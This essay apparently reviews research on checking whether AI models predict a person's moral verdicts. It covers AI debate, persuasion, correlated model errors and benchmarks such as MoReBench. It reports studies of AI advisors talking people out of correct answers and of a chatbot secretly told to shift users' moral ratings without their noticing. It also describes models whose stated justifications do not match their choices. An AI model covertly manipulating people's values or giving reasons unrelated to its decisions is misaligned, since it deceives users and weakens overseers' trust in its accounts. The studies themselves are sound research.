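The best evidence that debate between AI advisors helps people judge comes from factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisors. With a single advisor arguing for a randomly assigned answer, people's accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. With two advisors on opposite sides, it rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. When a single advisor argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, the person gave up the right answer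 about half the time.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, but did not improve among those who dealt with a single advocate. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier research found that judges became less accurate as a single advisor became more capable.

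The correct side in these experiments may have had better evidence to cite, an advantage that either side of a moral question might not have. If the owner still favors the predicted verdict after reading a good case against it, hearing only one side cannot explain her choice, but a longer discussion might have changed her mind.

Making the arguments for the two verdicts equally good is also hard, because a model may argue better for the verdict it predicted. Researchers should at least match the arguments in length and number of factual claims, and check the claims. The amount of information seems to matter a great deal. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI system to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Balanced arguments can also mislead, since a polished case for insulting a customer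 might make the owner hesitate over something she had never doubted.

Researchers can also tell a random half of the participants that the model predicts one verdict and tell the other half that it predicts the opposite. The difference between the two groups' answers shows how much of the endorsement comes from suggestion. In Krügel's experiment, changing ChatGPT's advice shifted the share of participants in favor of pushing by 43 percentage points.

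### What she would have said in March

Even a person who resists persuasion can only report what she thinks now. Suppose the owner wrote her instruction in March, the French customer writes in November, and a researcher then asks the owner what the assistant should do. By November she may have hired someone who speaks French, or lost a sale over an English reply. Either could change her answer, so asking her in November doesn't establish what she would have said in March.

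She could try to work out what she would have said, but the assistant may have changed her views without her noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various actions were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. On a nine-point scale, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency, and the changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so the researchers infer that they had not noticed its influence. The chatbot nearly always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled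 out this drift as the explanation.

Which judgment the assistant should predict depends on what the instruction is for. An owner who still runs her shop presumably wants the assistant to follow her current view. When someone carries out a will, it may be right to follow the earlier view, which researchers can record only by asking at the time. The owner could judge 50 imagined cases on the day she writes the instruction in March and judge them again in November. If she changed more answers than people usually do over a few days, her views have probably shifted. This test would cover only the cases that someone had thought of in March.

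### When several models agree

The last of the five tests, which needs no human answer, is to have several models predict the verdict and treat agreement as a sign that they are right. This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right about 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8 percent, so a unanimous prediction is correct more than 98 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80 percent of the time.

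Different models make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions.

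In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If all the errors have the same variance, averaging n forecasts whose errors correlate at r is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The three models were therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

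Those tests concerned facts, but models can also agree with one another where human judgment is the standard. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that, when judging which sentences in a text matter, models agreed with one another several times more than with human readers. However, MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a study of seven models on more than 10,000 Reddit dilemmas. The models often disagreed with one another, yet their combined verdicts came close to the human consensus. Combining models seems to help most when they differ, but unanimous predictions are then rarer.

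Disagreement between models is more useful to an assistant than agreement. If two models predict opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong or the case has no determinate verdict. Either is a good reason to ask the person.

### Scoring the reasoning instead

Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models by whether they are reasonable, the standard people apply to one another, rather than by whether their verdicts match human ones. They argue that a group's judgments cannot supply a correct answer because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

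This is a strong argument against treating the majority's verdict as morally correct, but a weaker one against scoring predictions, because a model can correctly predict the judgments of two people who disagree.

*MoReBench* scores models' reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria, which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for its 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically harmful to a good answer, to 3, for something critically important. Another model checks which criteria a response fulfills, and the weights determine the score. In one scenario, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but cutting back its help might hurt them in a tournament. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report in a blog post about the test, also titled *MoReBench*, that GPT-5-mini's response identified this conflict and focused on it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's response mentioned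 the harm to learning but then left it out of its reasoning. On average, the 14 models satisfied about 81 percent of the criteria on avoiding harm but 48 percent of those on weighing considerations logically.

Such scores can reveal problems that comparing verdicts alone would miss. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models closely tracked the majority human verdict but gave different moral grounds than people did. This difference matters in unforeseen cases. Suppose the owner wants formal English because it sounds professional, but a model infers that she wants it because her staff speak only English. Its replies will be the same under either reason until she hires a French speaker, whom it might then answer in French.

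But a reasoning score does not measure whether the verdict is the one a person would reach. *MoReBench* describes a test in which experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant, as intended for a test that should not favor either side. A model could therefore predict the wrong verdict every time without losing points, as long as it argued well. Checking whether a verdict is reasonable has the same limit. It would rule out insulting a customer, but a reply in English and a reply in both languages would both pass.

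The scores also depend heavily on how the criteria are written. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific, and another model reviewed the changes. They changed 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar (also a co-author of *Beyond Verdicts*) conclude that the models reason better than the original scores suggested. That may be so, but they relied on AI models to decide which criteria were unfair to such models. The new version also distinguishes less well between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. *MoReBench* also still requires human judgment, since experts had to think about each scenario before anyone could score a response to it.

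Some tests are designed to work without a human judgment on each case. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. Someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant, but one decision can cover thousands of cases. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model defends its verdict against a series of critical questions.

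A model can become more consistent and argue better without judging better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their small model by rewarding the arguments the model itself rated highest. When they swapped the order of the options in ambiguous scenarios, the model reversed its verdict in 14.3 percent of them before training and 6.6 percent after. But it also became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables (53.4 percent correct, down from 56.5) and more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some gave justifications that did not match their choices.

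A model's reasoning could still help researchers test its predictions if they scored it against the person's own reasons instead of an expert's. They would ask her why she reached her verdicts on the cases she can judge, then check whether the model had predicted both the verdicts and the reasons. A model that often predicted the right verdict for the wrong reason would deserve less trust on a case she cannot judge.
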